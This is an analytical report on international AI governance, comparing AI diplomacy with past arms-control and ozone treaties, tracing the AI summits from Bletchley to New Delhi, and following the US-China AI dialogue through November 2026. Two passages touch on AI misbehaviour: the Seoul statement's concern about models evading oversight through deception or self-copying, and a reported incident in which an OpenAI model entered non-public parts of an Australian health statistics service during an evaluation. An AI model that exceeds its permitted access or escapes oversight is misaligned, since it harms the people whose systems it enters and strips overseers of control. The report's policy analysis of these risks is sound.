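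Giving countries different obligations also achieves little if they would have met them anyway or can miss them without penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a separate emissions target for each industrialised country, but Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) argues that it changed behaviour very little. Britain and Australia met their targets with little effort and a lot of luck, while Canada and New Zealand greatly increased their emissions and faced no consequences.

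Research on actual agreements does not settle the dispute. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues call the supposed trade-off "too simple and probably misleading", because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect a trade-off in a group of countries' first trade agreement, when their preferences differ most, but not in follow-up agreements. AI diplomacy is mostly at the stage of first agreements.

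Tailoring obligations to different states also takes work. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, note that a single agreement for all states wastes incentives because it makes the same offer to states with very different compliance costs, while many bilateral agreements require much more negotiating. A single AI treaty with two or three levels of obligation might be a reasonable compromise. Countries with large AI developers could test models and share the results, while other countries could screen DNA orders and name an official to receive warnings.

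But Gilligan's model adds up every country's pollution, and some AI dangers don't add up that way. If one country lets a company publish an AI model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, strict rules elsewhere offer little protection. The worst country's figure then matters more than the total. A treaty that left country 5 at 1.34 would be better than one that left it at 2, but the other countries could not make up the difference by being stricter.

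### The test ban of 1963

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three.

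That July, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them without sending inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Americans refused to make the test ban depend on it, and the three governments promised only to discuss the idea.

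Dropping both issues led to a quick agreement that benefited public health, because American, Soviet and British tests stopped spreading radioactive fallout. But the arms race continued through underground tests, which account for roughly three-quarters of the 2,000 or so nuclear tests in history. Much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded along with the fallout. Governments did not adopt such a ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

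The encouraging lesson for AI is that rivals can agree on the parts they can check and leave out the rest. But risky activity could then move to whatever the agreement omits. If governments regulated only models that companies release to the public, developers could keep working on more dangerous ones in private.

The comparison with the 1963 nuclear test ban fails because dangerous uses of AI are harder to detect. Instruments could pick up an atmospheric explosion from another continent, and nobody could mistake it for civilian activity. The same AI model, however, can write a company's software and look for flaws in a hospital's network. The three governments that negotiated the ban also controlled all of their own bombs, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

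### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons, notably Mexico, wanted more in return for agreeing not to build them. The final 1968 text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It also required countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

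This is a close real-world parallel to the swap between testing and computing power. It brought the treaty nearly universal membership, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. In 1963, President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive.

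Offering peaceful nuclear technology as a reward had a drawback, because the technology could also help a country build weapons. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a member could be tempted to do the same. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

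The disarmament promise had a different weakness, which was that it set no deadline. Many countries without nuclear weapons feel that they kept their whole side of the bargain and got only part of what they were promised. Side issues can also block the members' review conferences, because these work by consensus. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia rejected the final document over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied.

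An AI agreement could repeat both problems. Poorer countries' calls for capacity-building resemble the earlier demand for reactors, and a vague promise might persuade them to sign but lose their trust a decade later. Hospitals and cyberwarfare units can use the same chips and data centres, and a government that sees export controls as leverage will want something in return for relaxing them.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. A power reactor typically needs uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. No comparable number separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI. Unlike plutonium, a stolen model can be copied at almost no cost. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear powers. An AI treaty with a similar cutoff date would soon be obsolete, as cheaper models caught up.

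### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol covered a small group of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, rather than air pollution as a whole. The initial list was five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. According to Gilligan, the treaty took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply.

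The delay was not enough for China and India, which stayed out at first. Hundreds of millions of their citizens were likely to buy refrigerators, and the old chemicals were cheap. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave governments another reason to join.

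The protocol is a poor example of bargaining without side payments, although supporters of narrow agendas like to cite it. Its subject was narrow, but the deal included money, technology and extra time. These all helped countries stop using the same chemicals, and countries could get them without settling separate disputes over debt or farm trade.

By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's fund has cost donors billions of dollars since 1990, and the United States at first opposed it, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate talks. The treaty's narrow focus on ozone also created a climate problem, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016, the members agreed to reduce those as well. This fits Johnson and Urpelainen's theory quite well,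 since solving one problem had made another worse. However, the governments responded by extending a working treaty rather than merging it with the climate talks.

Governments negotiated the original ozone agreement without scientific certainty. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) observes that the evidence for human damage to the ozone layer was less compelling at the time than the evidence for global warming was in 2010, although climate change was the more complex problem. Persistent diplomacy helped. According to Spector, Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, used informal consultations away from the main sessions to narrow the differences between governments. This history suggests that AI negotiators might make progress even before they agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

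The Montreal Protocol's economics are a weaker guide for AI talks. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes, so governments were giving up a product that could be replaced. With AI, the countries that most fear its dangers often want more of it, and there is no harmless substitute with the same abilities. A fund could pay for tests, security or computing time, but it would have to keep paying as models changed, whereas a refrigerator factory needed converting only once or twice.

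## How the AI summits moved from a narrow to a wide agenda

Between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, the agenda of the AI summits grew from two dangers of advanced AI to seven broad themes, most of them about benefits. The summits have no treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Each host has largely chosen the subject, so a promise from one meeting has lasted only if the next host, or somebody outside the summits, took it up. By contrast, when the members of the Montreal Protocol widened their treaty by adding chemicals, the old obligations stayed in force.

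### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* limited the scope of the first summit to two kinds of risk from advanced AI, misuse and loss of control. The government also limited the meeting to around 100 participants. It accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were risks too, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country at home. Those processes included work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that supports research on responsible AI.

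This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but Britain was sending the societal harms to meetings where nine of the countries at Bletchley mostly had no seat. These countries, which included China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

British officials didn't stick to their own narrow agenda either. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the summit's subject as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Even the introduction defined AI safety as preventing many types of harm, including psychological and economic harm to individuals, before narrowing the agenda to two.

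Unions and campaigners criticised the scope of the summit before it opened. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the event a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected to its emphasis on remote dangers and to the influence of AI companies. They wanted to hear from people whom an algorithm had already fired or unfairly profiled for a loan. Most of the civil society groups that came to London met at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them to Bletchley.

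Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar criticism from inside a government. Speaking at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit, she called for action on the full range of AI risks. She acknowledged larger dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, but she also described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was applying "existential" to the fate of one person rather than the survival of humanity. This was a fair moral point, but a summit that used the word her way would have had trouble excluding any AI harm from its agenda.

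The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union adopted was wider than the British programme. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the subjects they need to address, all of which they call "critically important". They welcome policies that could help developing countries build capacity. They also warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is the only use of the word "catastrophic" in any of the governments' summit texts.

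However, the signatories treated the two groups of concerns differently. On societal harms, they mainly welcomed the work of other forums. On advanced AI, they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on it. Britain also used the summit to commission a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and to launch its AI Safety Institute, as a minister told the UK Parliament. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bletchley therefore started a narrow programme of work while acknowledging a fairly wide range of concerns, and later hosts who wanted a wider agenda could quote its declaration.

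### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together. They added innovation and inclusivity to safety and presented the three as "interrelated goals". The ministers in Seoul still wrote more about severe risks than governments had at Bletchley, and in more detail, which suggests that a wider agenda does not automatically weaken the work on catastrophic risk.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains two texts. Leaders from ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that never mentions severe risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement that discusses them in detail and uses the word "severe" eight times. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons,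 or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and they wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The chapters on innovation and inclusivity are less demanding. Ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy use, welcomed efforts to retrain workers and committed to promoting AI education, but set no deadlines. The statement also recommends low-power AI chips, which reflects the influence of South Korea, a major chipmaker.

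China, the world's second AI power, attended but did not sign the most specific text on catastrophic risk in the summit series. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions in person, but does not list China as a signatory. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

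The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had urged governments in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* to keep catastrophic risk as the central focus of every summit. It proposed treating any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations as high-risk and prohibiting the release of its weights. It argued that this focus would affect only the most advanced models, so countries could govern the vast majority of their AI industries as they liked. The ministers adopted no such threshold or prohibition.

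Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, made promises of their own. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, but the thresholds and the promise to stop applied only to severe risks.

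### What the companies did with their promises

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Some of the twelve may not be among the sixteen companies that originally made the commitments, because more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

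The frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores make the frameworks look worse than they are, partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had led the work of adapting those criteria to AI. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores.

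A fairer test is to compare the frameworks with what the companies agreed in Seoul. They agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. The companies also agreed to give public reasons when their approach changed, but some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

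The promise to stop has a similar weakness. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three company policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment. But Stelling and colleagues report that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that it is often unclear who would decide. Several companies also judge their risk relative to that of their competitors, which gives them an excuse to lower their standards if a competitor does.

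Even so, the frameworks have remained in use after summit participants lost interest in them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit such a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Lawyers do not yet know what would count as a violation, and a company can lower its risk of committing one by promising little in its framework. Still, a voluntary pledge from a two-day meeting helped create something lawmakers could use, which most summit promises do not do.

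The ministers' promise had no comparable afterlife. The statement from the next summit contains no thresholds for severe risk and no proposal for any.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy, organised it around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell mainly under trust in AI. The rationale in the final statement is that AI should serve the public interest and that countries need to narrow the digital divides between them.

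Officials, companies and campaigners came to the summit from more than 100 countries. The summit statement sets out six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It also includes some concrete measures. Founding members launched a platform to fund public-interest AI projects. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments "launched there", but did not renew the work on thresholds.

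Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, attended the Paris summit and described it in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Participating organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion fund. Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the Bletchley agenda and was plainly disappointed, so other delegates may have judged the summit more favourably. But he also noticed that discussion of *current* harms was muted. He had every reason to complain that bias and jobs had pushed out catastrophic risks, yet he reported that all of these topics had given way to investment.

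The United States and Britain refused to sign, but their objections differed. Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate explanation. The Times, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that American officials had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The published text omits existential risk but covers the environment and refers to the UN General Assembly. Many observers suspected that its language on diversity and inclusion was another obstacle. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation.

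The British government wanted the text to offer more practical clarity on global governance and to do more to address the "harder questions around national security". A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Britain objected to the loss of the narrow agenda, while the United States objected to parts of the wide one. A redraft that satisfied Britain on risk might have been even less welcome to the United States.

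The Canadian list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries two days after the summit. Either way, the statement had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley's. China signed it, but six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States.

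### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven pillars, or *chakras*: access to AI resources, economic growth, trust and security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that representatives came from more than 100 countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers gain a share of a technology that American and Chinese companies dominate. It found the week stronger on investment than on commitments.

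The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it when the text came out. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That total consists of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so headlines about 91 countries are slightly wrong.

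The declaration contains almost nothing on severe risks. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which governments agree that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects". They also recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry and of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

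Societal harms received little more attention. The declaration doesn't mention discrimination, disinformation, surveillance, privacy or human rights. It treats work as a matter of skills and retraining, and the environment as a matter of efficient systems. Governments "take note" of seven initiatives and guidance documents, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers include Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia, and India might have lost some of those signatures if the declaration had included a firm passage on surveillance or political rights.

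Some AI companies made separate pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Among other things, they promised to provide evidence about AI's effects on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). That would be useful because the evidence on employment is still uncertain. But a company can provide such data without delaying a product, whereas in Seoul the companies had promised to stop if they could not make a model safe. The Indian government also encouraged the public to make pledges. New India Samachar (2026), one of its magazines, celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours.

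### The four texts compared

The table uses the governments' own texts. All four texts mention many other subjects, so the table includes only what the signatories agreed to do or support.

| Text | Signatories | Main themes | Commitments on catastrophic risk | Commitments on societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Safety of advanced AI | Build shared scientific understanding; develop national policies based on risk; support a research network | Few of its own; relies largely on other forums |
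| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seek proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris; cooperate on safety testing | Promote AI education and capacity-building; encourage lower energy use |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; 61 countries in a later count | Access, trust, innovation, work, sustainability, international cooperation | None; takes note of earlier voluntary commitments | Support observatories on jobs and energy; continue work on information integrity |
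| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Access, growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills, efficiency | None | Takes note of voluntary principles on retraining; recognises others on efficiency |

Societal harms took the place of catastrophic risks to some extent in Paris, where governments supported new bodies to study jobs and energy. In New Delhi, the table's columns for catastrophic risks and societal harms are both weak. The agenda had widened mostly towards benefits and access, which many poorer countries wanted, and much less towards the harms that the unions and Harris had raised in 2023.

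### Did widening cause the loss of focus?

The agenda widened before the commitments on catastrophic risk disappeared, which supports the idea that the widening caused their disappearance. The limits on ministers' time suggest how this could happen. But Seoul is a strong counterexample. Its hosts tripled the number of headline goals, and the ministers still wrote the most precise passages on severe risk in the series, probably because safety kept its own chapter and Britain was a co-host. If so, adding subjects does little damage as long as someone with influence protects the original one.

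A larger membership can't be the whole explanation either. New members may have made strong language about catastrophic harm harder to agree on, but of the 28 countries that warned of such harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text, which doesn't mention it.

Changes of government explain part of the shift. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, while Donald Trump's had been in office for three weeks when Vance spoke in Paris. Britain changed government in July 2024, and both countries later removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. However, the elections came too late to explain the French agenda. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already refer to the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen the name before the British election and almost six months before the American one.

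The new governments did not behave consistently either. The Trump administration refused a wide text in Paris but accepted one in New Delhi that no longer included the human rights language or the UN initiatives. This suggests that it cared more about particular clauses than about how wide the agenda was. Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. It rejected the Paris statement partly for neglecting national security, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had even less on severe risks. The objection may have been sincere in 2025, but it was evidently not a fixed condition for British support. Britain would also have been uncomfortable staying outside a text that both Washington and Beijing had endorsed.

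Competition over AI better explains why both kinds of harm received less attention. A government that uses a summit to attract investors has little reason to dwell on biological weapons, and not much more to dwell on discrimination. The investment announcements in Paris and the emphasis on growth in New Delhi fit this explanation well. But this motive did not force hosts to choose a particular agenda. Countries were already competing over AI in 2023, when Britain, which also wanted investment, chose to hold a summit about AI's dangers.

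The host's power to set the agenda without the other hosts' permission can explain the focus of all four summits. Britain chose the two risks, South Korea added efficient chips, France moved safety under the theme of trust, and India put access and development first. But the most powerful guests have a good deal of influence over how strongly the final text can deal with the host's chosen subjects. France could not get an American signature, and India got one only for a text that required very little of anyone.

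Widening the agenda probably mattered mainly because it made the safety of advanced AI easier to neglect. If the summits had stayed limited to that subject, a host that ignored it would have had nothing to hold a summit about. Once they covered AI in general, France and India could drop the work on thresholds and still fill a programme. Four meetings are too few to prove this, especially as the political climate was changing at the same time.

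After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it would be a mistake to use the Indian summit to combine extreme risks, societal harms and the acceleration of AI. He thought each deserved its own process, and that a combined meeting would produce "watered down outputs" and set the communities against one another. He also expected the Trump administration to find talks limited to the most advanced models less threatening than broad regulation. The New Delhi declaration was weak, but it isn't a clean test of his prediction because India hardly tried to include extreme risks. The Seoul summit, which did combine extreme risks with other goals, is evidence against his prediction.

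### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The return of the word "safe" is a small change from New Delhi, but the published plans don't mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, or provide for the two separate tracks that Oxford researchers have proposed. The office says it has deliberately left the framework open enough to respond to new developments.

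The Swiss are more specific about societal harms. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported an early announcement that human rights and fundamental rights would be one focus of the meeting. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for a group of about 40 governments and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé. He also wanted developing countries to take part fully in AI, a theme Switzerland intends to stress in Geneva. The two priorities announced a month later do not mention human rights, though the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" are broad enough to include them.

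The Geneva summit seems likely to continue India's agenda. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider welcomed the Indian summit's focus on people, progress and the planet, and added that governments must respect human dignity and autonomy. He reported that many governments and organisations were already sending suggestions for Geneva. They can make more at Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events open to officials, researchers, companies and civil society. Anyone who wants the Seoul thresholds back on the agenda could raise them at these events.

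Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate the preparations as the Swiss government's delegate. She has long experience persuading governments to fund shared scientific work, which could help if the Geneva summit returns to testing and evidence. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the official agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the 2028 summit will take place in the United Arab Emirates, and that host will be free to change direction again.

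## The US-China dialogue as a test of a narrow agenda

As the summits took on more subjects, the United States and China tried to limit their own AI talks to very few. A narrow agenda should have its best chance in these talks, because only two governments have to agree and a serious accident could hurt them both. But the two governments also have more disputes that could get in the way than almost any other pair.

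### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, mainly to discuss its military uses. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the disappointing result on a mismatch of delegates. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted to politics and trade, and afterwards China's foreign ministry publicly objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

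Better-matched delegations might have stayed on the subject longer. But objecting to American restrictions was Chinese government policy, so a Chinese engineer would probably have had instructions to raise the objection too.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a success for a very narrow agenda, but it required little concession from either side. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government made its policy depend on the other's. Each wanted the restraint for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

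The talks might have ended there without Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. This scheme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart the talks.

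At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". The agreement attracted little attention. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. But Trump told reporters on the flight home that AI guardrails and H200 chips, from the American company Nvidia, had both been on the agenda, according to The Next Web. Safety and chip exports were therefore part of the same talks from the start.

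### One dialogue with two names

The first session of the dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held it under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", where they also discussed tariff cuts and a trade council. The ministry did not name the AI session's topics or participants.

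During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formalized the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both measures together as the seventh of eight outcomes.

The American and Chinese texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if they had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary hospital program was an "SI incident".

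The two governments also differed slightly on timing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese government as promising it "in" November.

### A channel for undefined incidents

Before Xi's visit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House text doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

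The same report includes a good test case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could reasonably call this a minor breach for the company and Australia to sort out. A Chinese official could reply that a model had entered a foreign government's system during a test, which is what an early warning of loss of control would look like.

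A vague definition has some advantages. Agreeing on a threshold first might take the two governments years, and without one, either can use the channel to send any warning it thinks worthwhile. But the lack of a threshold also lets either side keep quiet. Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

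Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, the USS Liberty, and had no other purpose. The Soviets could see the aircraft and needed only an explanation. With AI, a government may not know whose system is in its networks. A warning might then be the first evidence that anything had happened, and sending it would reveal what the sender's model could do.

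### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. News outlets reported two agreements on AI, one on "minimum guardrails" and one on human involvement in military decisions. China's official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither. Its only sentence on AI reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

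| Subject | China's official account | American statements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | Xi calls for closer coordination | Trump wants "minimum guardrails" |
| Human control | Xi says AI must always remain under it | Bessent wants human judgement "firmly in command" |
| Military decisions | Not mentioned | Bessent announces an agreement that humans must be involved |
| Action plan | Both sides agree to draw one up for the whole relationship | No separate plan for AI announced |

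The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi share a strong interest in AI and think it good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", so the two leaders agreed on very little. The same article quotes Trump as opposing strong regulation of AI.

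Bessent announced the military agreement in a television interview on 20 November. He gave two versions, both reported in the same AsiaOne article. The first was that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. Both versions are also weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which called for human control, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets takes part in the decision but hardly controls it.

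The agreement may still be real, because Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include it and Chinese officials have not disputed Bessent's claim. But it covers far more weapons than the nuclear statement did, and a government could break it without anyone outside its armed forces finding out. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

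### Did the November exchange take place?

The leaders discussed AI in November, so in a loose sense the governments kept their promise. It is less clear whether officials held a second session of the dialogue. On 8 October, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting under the new arrangement would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes had found no separate date for a session.

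Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean either holding the promised exchange or preparing for it. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. Officials may have met privately, but the presidents can't have spent much time on methods of testing AI models, since they also covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan in an hour. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

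### How each government describes the scope

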